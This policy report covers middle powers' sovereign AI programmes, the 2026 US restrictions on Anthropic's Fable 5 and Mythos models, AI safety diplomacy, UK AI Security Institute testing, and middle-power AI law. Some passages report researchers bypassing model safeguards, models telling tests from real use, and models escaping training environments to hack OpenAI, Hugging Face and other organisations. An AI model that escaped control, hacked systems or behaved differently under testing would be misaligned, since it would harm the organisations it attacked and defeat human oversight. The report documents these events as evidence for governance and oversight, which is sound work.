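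Germany and Canada launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 to cooperate on secure compute, research and talent. It began with a declaration of intent, which doesn't oblige either government to build anything. Germany could offer industrial customers and Canada could offer Cohere's models, but both would still have to buy their AI chips from the same American company. There is no sign that the alliance has made a leading developer move faster.

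### India's market

India has also put independence ahead of reaching the frontier. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* groups it with Brazil, Mexico and South Africa as countries that build their own AI to avoid "technological vassalage", not to beat the leaders. India's particular reason is language, since a model that works well in English may be of little use to a farmer who speaks only Marathi or Odia.

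India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with about $1.25 billion over five years. The mission rents out more than 38,000 AI chips to researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices. It also lent the start-up Sarvam AI 4,096 H100s for six months to build a national model. At a third of their peak speed, those chips could perform 2 to 4 × 10^25 operations in that time, somewhat more than the state gives each team in South Korea's contest. Sarvam presented a 105-billion-parameter model at the global AI summit in Delhi in February 2026.

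The budget for India's AI mission prioritized compute over safety. It set aside 44% of the money for compute, more than 200 times the 0.2%, or about $2.5 million, set aside for "safe and trusted AI". Some of the mission's other projects may include safety work, and India has since set up a safety institute as a network of universities and research bodies.

India depends on American chips and, for its best models, on American companies. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries, including India. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally repealed it in November 2026. India is not among the five countries that now face extra licensing because of smuggling, but the Commerce Department can add countries to that list.

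In return, India can offer a large market. In late 2025 OpenAI gave Indian users a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan, and Google made a similar offer through the telecoms company Jio. India is also becoming a host for data centres, with Google planning to spend $15 billion on a hub in the port city of Visakhapatnam. The government could use the size of its market to bargain for safety tests or guaranteed access, but it has mostly sought investment and cheap services.

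Sarvam's models are too far behind the frontier to make leading developers move faster. Indian users might speed up development slightly, because companies that compete for them need more computing power and can show investors faster growth. No developer is known to have released a model early because of India.

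## Case report: US limits on access in 2026 and the responses

Most of the national AI programmes are motivated partly by the fear that a foreign supplier might cut off access. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models, and Anthropic had to switch both off for everyone. The one meant for general use was unavailable for 19 days. Commentators soon predicted that countries which lose access will build their own models. If they are right, American attempts to limit who controls dangerous models could increase the number of frontier developers, though there is little evidence of this so far.

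### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic set the first limits itself. In early April it gave only about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, through its Project Glasswing programme. The organisations were meant to find and fix flaws in important software before other developers released similar models.

Most of the named partners were American technology companies and banks, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute also got access, and in April it published its tests of the model in simulated cyberattacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that month that British banks were due to get access next.

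The EU waited until June, when its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was due to become the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme. Business Today (2026), citing the Financial Times, lists Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea among the countries, and NATO, Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom among the organisations. So by early June most of the richer middle powers had at least one organisation in the programme, though often it was a company rather than a ministry.

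The restrictions kept the model from criminals, but also from most of the world's defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and predicts that many other developers would have comparable models within six to twelve months. A country outside the programme therefore had less time to repair its software before attackers got similar tools.

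### Nineteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both versions to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

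The reason for the order is still in dispute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model find software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. The company has an obvious interest in this account, and outsiders can't check it against the order because the government has not published the letter. Tech Policy Press also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

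According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the US had never before applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. Woodward and Rogoyski write that US law had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export. If it now does, the US can cut off a country that uses American models over the internet, even though no hardware or files cross a border.

Allied governments responded by asking for exemptions. Within two days, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, was reportedly seeking one for Britain, but *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) reported on 22 June that the Trump administration was not expected to agree. On 17 June, President Macron and other G7 leaders discussed with AI executives whether "trusted partners" could get access, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way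 Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). According to The National (2026), Ursula von der Leyen argued at the G7 meeting that sharing the best models was in both sides' interest because their financial systems are interconnected.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter against the Amazon technique. Mythos 5 had begun to return after the government approved it on 26 June, but only for a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating on behalf of its foreign partners. In September its successor, Mythos 5.1, was still restricted to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The 19-day loss of access therefore applies only to Fable 5, as restricted access has become normal for Mythos, the version with the fewest safeguards.

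OpenAI faced a milder form of the same pressure. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request and did not want this to become the default, partly because it kept the best tools from "global partners". The general release followed on 9 July. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official said that companies do not need permission to release a model. Unlike the order to Anthropic, the GPT-5.6 limits did not single out foreigners, but most foreign customers still had to wait.

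### Pax Silica and its Chinese counterpart

While the United States was restricting models, it was also recruiting allies to Pax Silica, a group of countries that promise to cooperate on AI supply chains, from minerals to chips and models. The State Department launched the group in December 2025, and Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part from the start. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, according to Startmag. Brookings gave the same figure in September.

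It is unclear how much members have to do. *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*, in Science Business, quotes one observer as saying the initiative looked like "a largely symbolic gesture". Agence Europe reports that the declaration is not legally binding and that the European Commission wanted the United States to confirm in return that it would guarantee the EU's access to advanced chips.

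The EU joined Pax Silica late because France had objected. According to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026), a Commission official travelled to the United States to sign on 23 June. The Fable 5 suspension was then in effect, but the EU had started the process before it began, so the timing was partly coincidence. Still, the Commission could have delayed signing in protest, and it chose not to.

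On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found China's rival organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China describes as a body for international cooperation and governance. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China proposed WAICO a year earlier, so it can't have been a response to the Anthropic order, though the order may have made it easier to recruit members.

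Kazakhstan joined both groups, but American officials may not accept dual membership for long. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed a separate American statement on AI in June. According to Brookings, the draft treats Pax Silica as a commitment that countries cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

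Brookings points out that the draft never mentions China and that its wording could also cover a project among middle powers. If the United States enforced such a rule, Japan or South Korea might have to choose between Pax Silica and a joint model with Europe. American policy could then discourage the competitors that the June order is said to have provoked.

### Does exclusion breed new competitors?

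The United States used to degrade the civilian signal of its GPS satellites, and it kept the ability to deny the service after it stopped in 2000. Europe, Russia and China all developed alternatives, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski see a close parallel with frontier AI, because even a friendly government's assurances are never fully credible.

The parallel with GPS is weaker on cost. A navigation system stays useful for many years, while a frontier model falls behind within months and the next one costs much more to train. Europe could afford to duplicate GPS, but five American companies expect their investment in 2026 alone to be more than ten times the combined price of all three GPS alternatives. This assumes that the price, given as "tens of billions", is below 70 billion.

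Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, was already describing a rush towards sovereign AI four days after the order. Whitford, Patel and Newman (2026), in *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down*, reported the day before that the debate had revived in India and Europe. Both articles appeared too early to show whether governments would spend any more. The programmes themselves are a better test:

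| Government | Already under way before 12 June | Since then | New money for building models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | gigafactory plan of February 2025, with a €20 billion target | tender on 30 July with up to €10 billion of public money | no |
| United Kingdom | £500 million Sovereign AI fund; a national open-weight model due in late 2026 | £500 million for testing, cyber defence and protecting public services | no |
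| Japan | funding from the fiscal year that began in April | Noetra's launch event in July | probably not |
| South Korea | knockout contest, since June 2025 | 4.7 trillion won frontier programme in the 2027 budget | yes, if parliament approves it |
| France and Germany | joint AI research centre in preparation | offices planned from July | no figure known |

The EU is the clearest case, and it counts against the claim. The Commission presented a package on technological sovereignty only days before the suspension (Szczepanski, 2026, *Fable 5*), so any later measure under that heading may carry out an existing plan. The gigafactory tender came out seven weeks after the order but did not increase public funding. European governments still disagreed about how much they were willing to spend on becoming less dependent (Euronews, 2026).

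Britain's extra £500 million doesn't fund a competitor to Claude. Japan's Noetra launched in July, but planning probably began before the order, since 44 investors could hardly have agreed on a five-year programme in the month after it.

South Korea comes closest to supporting the claim. Its frontier programme is new and large by middle-power standards, and the government linked it to Mythos. But other countries worried about what Mythos could do as well as about how few of them could use it. Korean ministers spoke of cyber threats, and three of the country's largest technology companies were already on the access list in early June. The government might have wanted a stronger Korean model even if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone.

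We found no new funding for national models in India or Canada since June, though a full comparison of their budgets might reveal some.

Countries can also respond to exclusion by switching suppliers. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some will turn to Chinese AI, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, says customers in Europe and Asia are already looking elsewhere. Neither gives figures for how many have switched. Paying customers would help Chinese developers catch up, which makes a disaster more likely in Armstrong and colleagues' model, even though no new competitor would be added. The effect would be smaller if foreign users ran free open-weight models on their own machines.

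The 19-day suspension is weak evidence of what a long one would do. Fable 5 was back before most parliaments could have debated a response, and customers could use other American models in the meantime. Large public programmes such as the gigafactories take far longer to organise. A year-long ban covering every American developer might well have a different effect.

The comparison could also understate the effect of exclusion, because governments feared losing access long before June, and some of the spending in the "before" column was a response to that fear. The comparison can detect only the extra effect of an actual cut-off, which so far looks small.

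The episode is much better evidence about American power. The US government withdrew a commercial model within hours, gave no public criteria, and at first made no exception for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski expect it to use this power again, though they acknowledge that they are generalising from one case.

### Staying supplied without building

A country that fears another cut-off could negotiate guaranteed access. Woodward and Rogoyski want the United States to publish its criteria for restrictions, consult allies in advance and exempt their cyber defenders. The Netherlands, for example, could offer its position in the chip supply chain in return. This approach requires little spending, but it depends on the US government keeping a promise it might want to break. A guarantee with no emergency exception would also be dangerous, because it could prevent officials from withdrawing an unsafe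 model. Anthropic objected to the June order but still said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent legal process.

Local hosting means running models on machines in the country. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars for government and critical infrastructure. The machines alone offer little protection, since an American developer could still withdraw a closed model from a data centre in Paris. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS finding that national data centres mostly shift a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another.

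Hosting works better with an open-weight fallback. Governments would keep copies of the weights, own enough hardware to run them and regularly practise switching over. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, which any country in the table could easily obtain, although serving a whole population would take many more. China might stop publishing its best models, and in July there were reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese ones. Governments could still use their stored copies in either case, but these would gradually fall behind newer models. Storing weights that are already public adds little risk of misuse, though publishing a new model can add a lot.

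Countries could also pool their capacity. The UAE has financed a supercomputer in India that uses American chips, and the EU already shares supercomputers among its members. Smaller states could share testing teams, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Brookings would extend pooling to large training runs. Countries that did this would be building models together, and a coalition that spent enough could become a new competitor, a result the other options avoid.

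## The record of international coordination

Middle powers have no say in when an American or Chinese company releases a model, but since 2023 they have hosted most of the large meetings on AI safety and built the best-known government testing body. The meetings have produced many declarations but changed little about what frontier developers do. Testing has achieved more, because developers have fixed flaws that British testers found in their models, although none is known to have postponed a release because of those flaws.

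### From Hiroshima to New Delhi

The United States and China have both signed only two of the main texts:

| Text | Led by | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Process code, October 2023 | Japan | G7 | yes | no |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU | yes | yes |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | 10 countries and the EU | yes | no |
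| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Council of Europe | 10 at first, including the EU | yes | no |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | France and India | 58 countries | no | yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | India | nearly 90 countries and organisations | yes | yes |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | France | 9 governments | no | no |

Japan launched the Hiroshima Process while it chaired the G7. Through it, the G7 agreed on a set of principles and a voluntary code of conduct, in which it asks developers to test advanced models before release, report their limitations and protect the weights. The G7 published both documents two days before Britain's summit at Bletchley Park, and some commentators read the timing as a snub to the British effort, according to the British Foreign Policy Group (BFPG, 2023). In 2025 the OECD began publishing companies' own accounts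 of how they follow the code. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The accounts made their practices easier to compare, but the OECD doesn't check them for accuracy.

The signatories at Bletchley recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain had insisted on inviting China despite reported objections from other governments and unease in Parliament. BFPG considers this the summit's main success. Washington or Beijing probably could not have hosted such a meeting and got the other to sign. But the declaration promised little beyond further talks. A smaller group, without China, agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

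Bletchley also brought one early change in companies' conduct. Just before the summit, the British government published a 42-point outline of best practice for frontier developers, according to the University of Cambridge. It also asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies, and six did, which let researchers compare the policies with the outline. Publishing a policy is a much smaller step than following it, but outsiders had little to hold the companies to before.

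In Seoul six months later, sixteen companies made safety commitments, and governments agreed to link their new testing institutes. China attended but did not sign.

The Paris summit of February 2025 moved away from safety and towards AI adoption, as CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* notes. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), the 58 signatories called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. The United States refused to sign, as did Britain, which had founded the summit series at Bletchley fifteen months earlier. IT Pro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that Britain thought the text lacked "practical clarity" and failed to address national security, while the American vice president, JD Vance, warned against over-regulation.

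Both countries signed again in New Delhi a year later. The declaration was voluntary and dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI. Some companies also promised to test their models in more languages, which has little to do with catastrophic risk, though it may well help Indian users. More countries signed the summit declarations as the demands on frontier AI companies became lighter.

### A treaty and a UN panel

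The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the day it opened for signature, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Signing alone does not bind a state, and the treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members.

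Parties to the convention promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the risks of AI systems and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. But the convention does not cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt work that protects national security and choose how to deal with private companies. It sets no limit on training and no test for dangerous capabilities. No frontier developer is known to have changed a model because of it.

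The United Nations has the widest membership but the least control over developers. In August 2025, after negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence on civilian AI, and the dialogue gives every country a chance to discuss it. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed.

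Chatham House doubts that the UN process can constrain the leaders in AI, because the UN generally cannot override states on technology and seeking consensus tends to weaken its agreements. The UN panel could still be useful to a government, such as Kenya's or Uruguay's, that has no AI testers of its own. There is no sign that the panel has affected how anyone trains a frontier model.

### How the UK AI Security Institute gets to see a model

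Britain founded its AI safety institute in November 2023, with a first commitment of £100 million over two years. Chatham House calls this a significant investment but less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. Developers voluntarily give the institute access to their models, often before public release, and some also provide versions without the usual safeguards.

The institute's staff test whether a model can help someone make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or act on its own in ways its developer did not intend. They also test its safeguards by looking for prompts that get it to answer dangerous requests.

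By late 2025 the institute's testers had broken the safeguards of every system they had examined, but the work was getting harder. Finding a general way around the biological safeguards took them about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Developers can therefore make misuse considerably harder, at least for people less skilled than the institute's staff, but a published safety policy does not show whether they have done so.

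Developers have changed their systems in response. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that it had made fixes as a result. Anthropic said the same month that British and American government testers had found ways past its safeguards, and that it had patched some and redesigned part of the system after one attack. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the total at dozens of vulnerabilities found in pre-release tests.

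This is the clearest case of a middle power making frontier models safer without adding a competitor to the race. The evidence is limited because most of the details come from the companies, which decide what to publish and have an incentive to describe the fixes they made rather than the ones they refused to make. The known fixes also concern safeguards against misuse. None required a company to give up a capability or wait another three months, so they show that developers accept the institute's help when it requires little sacrifice.

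### What the institute can't compel

The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, delay its release or make a developer fix a flaw. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that several of the leading companies had still not let the institute test their models before release. Access improved that summer, when Anthropic provided Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch.

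In 2026 the US government became a bigger obstacle to the UK AI Security Institute's access to models than the companies were. The institute had already lost access to Anthropic's newest models during the June suspension. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A US official said the request was made "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

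The request became public on 24 September, two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes the new models as ones the institute would not get to test. Pre-release testing often has to fit into a few weeks, so even a short interruption can mean missing a whole generation of models.

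The White House reversed its decision after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) treats this as a sign of a softer American attitude to international safety work, and Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) calls it a big win for Britain. Britain's part in the reversal is unclear. The institute has some bargaining power if British officials persuaded Washington that their tests were useful to American security, but if the White House simply changed its mind, it could soon do so again.

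A British law could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing the present arrangement would take legislation. A developer could respond by launching late in Britain or not at all. If the American government ordered a developer not to share a model, the developer would have to break one country's rules or the other's. The requirement would therefore be more useful if several large markets adopted it together.

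### The network, and evidence that governments share

Britain's institute became a model for others. The governments that had agreed in Seoul to link their institutes launched an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In late 2025 the network, which does not include China, took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

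The members have tried out tests together, partly to find out why two institutes can get different results from the same model. In these joint exercises, small choices in test set-up affected the scores, and safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. This work is necessary because any agreement that limits dangerous capabilities will need governments to agree on whether a model has them.

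The network has also spread British methods. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running tests. Reuters reported that more countries wanted to learn from the institute after it tested Claude Mythos in April 2026, and that Britain planned to publish its best practice on evaluation at the network's July meeting. Spreading these methods is an achievement, but it doesn't give any member the right to run the tests.

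Bletchley's other lasting product is the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute, with advisers nominated by some 30 countries, including China. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report deliberately recommends no policies, so governments with opposing views can support it more easily.

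The second edition warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. The usefulness of every institute in the network depends on models behaving the same way in tests as they do elsewhere.

Chatham House argues that international agreements need shared assessments of risk, and that countries increasingly can't agree on basic facts. The Safety Report is a partial counterexample, since Chinese and Western experts have both worked on it. But the United States, which supported the first edition, declined to back the second. The report has not led the leading countries to adopt shared limits, and no developer is known to have changed its plans because of it.

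### The autumn of 2026

Diplomacy sped up after a series of accidents. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment in July and hacked OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three organisations that month. Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi K3 also acted outside the intended limits of their tests.

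On 21 September a group of mostly smaller powers responded with a statement backed by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) introduces the statement by pointing to AI systems that had got around testing safeguards. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. The statement asks for more than any of the summit texts did, but its signatories can require a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou to test its models only as a condition for selling in their own markets.

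The same week, Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump in Washington. Expectations were low, and Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that the two men could create political space simply by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries (ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026)). The visit produced slightly more than that, as the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue* (2026)).

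Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks.

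No middle power took part in either meeting. A channel for incidents could matter more than all the summit declarations, because it connects the two governments that have authority over frontier developers. It could also go unused. The two countries have announced no rules for what they must report, and there is no public case of either using the channel.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, between the two Trump–Xi meetings, President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. Six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies signed the resulting Paris Call on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The text stayed open for endorsements, and the list in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety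 and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer includes the Japanese company Sakana AI.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the call, and that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, although Bessent took part in the discussion.

The most concrete promise is that frontier developers will have mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This covers the period before release, when OpenAI's models escaped in July. Developers and governments also promise to share information about serious incidents, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

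The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could keep doing what it did before and still comply. The French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

The Paris Call also acknowledges the danger of people removing safeguards from open-weight models. Mistral and Hugging Face, which depend on open models, signed it, but it includes no request that they withhold anything. In the four weeks since the declaration, no company has announced a change in conduct because of it. That is a short time to rebuild shutdown procedures, so it would be premature to call the declaration a failure.

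### Did the earlier forums prepare the ground?

Supporters of middle-power diplomacy can reply that it is valuable as preparation. On this view, Hiroshima, Bletchley and Seoul supplied the testing methods, vocabulary and personal contacts that governments needed once the dangers became obvious, even if the declarations changed little.

The evidence supports the view that early coordination laid the groundwork for later cooperation on testing methods, at least among American allies. The Paris Call names the Hiroshima Process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork, and it gives the institutes' network a role in making test results comparable. Britain's institute came out of the same push as the Bletchley summit, and its work led to the fixes at OpenAI and Anthropic. Without those three years of preparation, the governments in Paris would have had fewer working institutions to refer to.

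There is little evidence that meetings such as the Bletchley summit influenced contacts between Washington and Beijing. The timing is partly consistent with an influence. Two weeks after Bletchley, Xi and President Biden agreed to hold talks on AI, which took place in Geneva in May 2024, and that November they agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But officials had been preparing the Biden–Xi meeting separately, and no participant is known to have credited Bletchley with the result. Bessent attended both the Paris discussion and the talks with China, but that overlap doesn't show that one affected the other.

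China's absence from the network also weakens the claim, because the methods that middle powers helped develop have spread mainly among countries that already cooperate with the United States. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. The new US–China channel has so far adopted neither the network's tests nor the common classification of incidents that the Paris signatories want to develop. Adopting either would be good evidence that the preparation was useful.

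A rival explanation is that governments act in response to accidents rather than summits. In March, before the summer's incidents, Chatham House (2026) argued that competition makes coordination close to impossible under normal conditions, and that states should prepare agreements to use after an AI-driven crisis. Events since July, including the 21-country statement, the US–China dialogue and the Paris Call, somewhat fit this prediction. Trump's AI task force also said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times.

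The timing suggests that middle powers have most influence just after an incident, if they already have a workable text and a few countries ready to sign it. It isn't proof, because Amodei's call for a slowdown and the release of stronger models came in the same months. The response has also stopped well short of limiting what anyone may train.

### Britain's turn at the G20

Britain now wants to lead such an effort. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that other middle powers increasingly see a need to cooperate, and urges Britain to help. In October the British government was preparing to call for international regulation, as Butcher reported. After the Paris meeting, it wanted to take AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

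Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. The group includes the United States, China and most of the larger middle powers, so it avoids the main weakness of the Paris Call. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) describes the presidency as a chance to secure guardrails against losing control of AI, provided both superpowers join.

That condition will be hard to meet. The G20 works by consensus, so either country can block a text or weaken it until it resembles the New Delhi declaration. Britain also depends on Washington for the pre-release access that makes its institute influential. The September request shows how quickly Britain could lose that access, a risk its government would have to weigh when pressing for rules the White House dislikes.

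A coalition could spread this risk by having several institutes seek access together, so that shutting out Britain would also mean shutting out Japan, Canada and the EU. The network has the members to do this but no joint agreement with the developers. Brookings observes of Pax Silica that middle powers without a framework of their own tend to gather around one convened by the United States.

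## Audits of laws and of developers' safety practice

Nearly all the summit texts are voluntary, so a middle power that wants to bind a frontier developer has to use its own law. Only the EU and South Korea have binding, economy-wide rules for companies that build general-purpose models, and the EU has started questioning the leading American developers under its rules. The middle powers' own developers have an uneven safety record, but their open models seem to add little to the danger that Chinese open-weight models already pose.

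### Twenty jurisdictions, provision by provision

Schwab and colleagues examined middle-power AI law one provision at a time. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 they searched the official texts of nineteen countries and the EU, and found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that deal with general-purpose AI. They looked for provisions in four areas:

- risk assessment: who must look for large-scale dangers
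- evaluation: who must test a model or check its developer's claims
- prohibitions: which uses or capabilities a country forbids, and who watches for breaches
- incident reporting: who must tell the authorities after serious harm

The researchers recorded a document's legal force separately from its wording, because a voluntary guideline can contain the word "must". They recorded 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences, which are areas where a complete search found nothing. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, helped with about 80% of these records, and the researchers checked its work against the original texts.

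Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these binding provisions, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea 8, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own. Coverage is much broader when non-binding provisions are included, with sixteen jurisdictions addressing at least three of the four areas, or fifteen according to the paper's conclusion. The difference seems to be Germany, which reaches three only through EU law.

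The gap is clearest for evaluation. Of 136 provisions on it, six are binding, and only two of those require developers to evaluate their own models. These two are in the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. Yet Schwab and colleagues state in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a developer. They don't explain the discrepancy, so it seems safest to treat the EU's duty as the only clear one and South Korea's as a borderline case.

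Most evaluation provisions (90 of 136) allow or require organisations to assess themselves, and few define what counts as failing. Only two documents, one from the EU and one from Britain's AI Security Institute, call for tests of how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which is arguably the most important thing to measure for biological weapons.

The prohibitions mostly do not address catastrophic risk. Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. One concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. Officials can test a model for a forbidden capability before its release, but they can punish a forbidden use only after someone has tried it, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

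Incident-reporting rules are even more limited. Half the jurisdictions do not themselves require serious AI incidents to be reported, and outside the EU no model developer has a binding duty to report them.

The number of provisions is a poor guide to how strictly a country regulates AI developers. Britain has 44, more than almost any other country in the study, but only twelve are binding. Those twelve are all in two laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. The study also leaves out defence and national security, where some of the strictest rules may be secret. It takes much of its framework from EU law, which helps the EU score well.

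### What the EU requires of the most capable models

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to any company that puts one on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as the European Commission explains. The strictest duties apply to models above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, unless the developer persuades the Commission that its model carries no such risk.

Developers of these models must notify the Commission once they know they are building one. They must test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also protect it against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties. According to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the exemption from transparency rules for open-source models doesn't cover models in the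 systemic-risk class.

The Code of Practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, and companies choose whether to sign. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the research group FAR.AI's website, signatories must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They also write a safety framework and send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

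*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, but it still has the same legal duties and can expect more questions from the AI Office about how it meets them.

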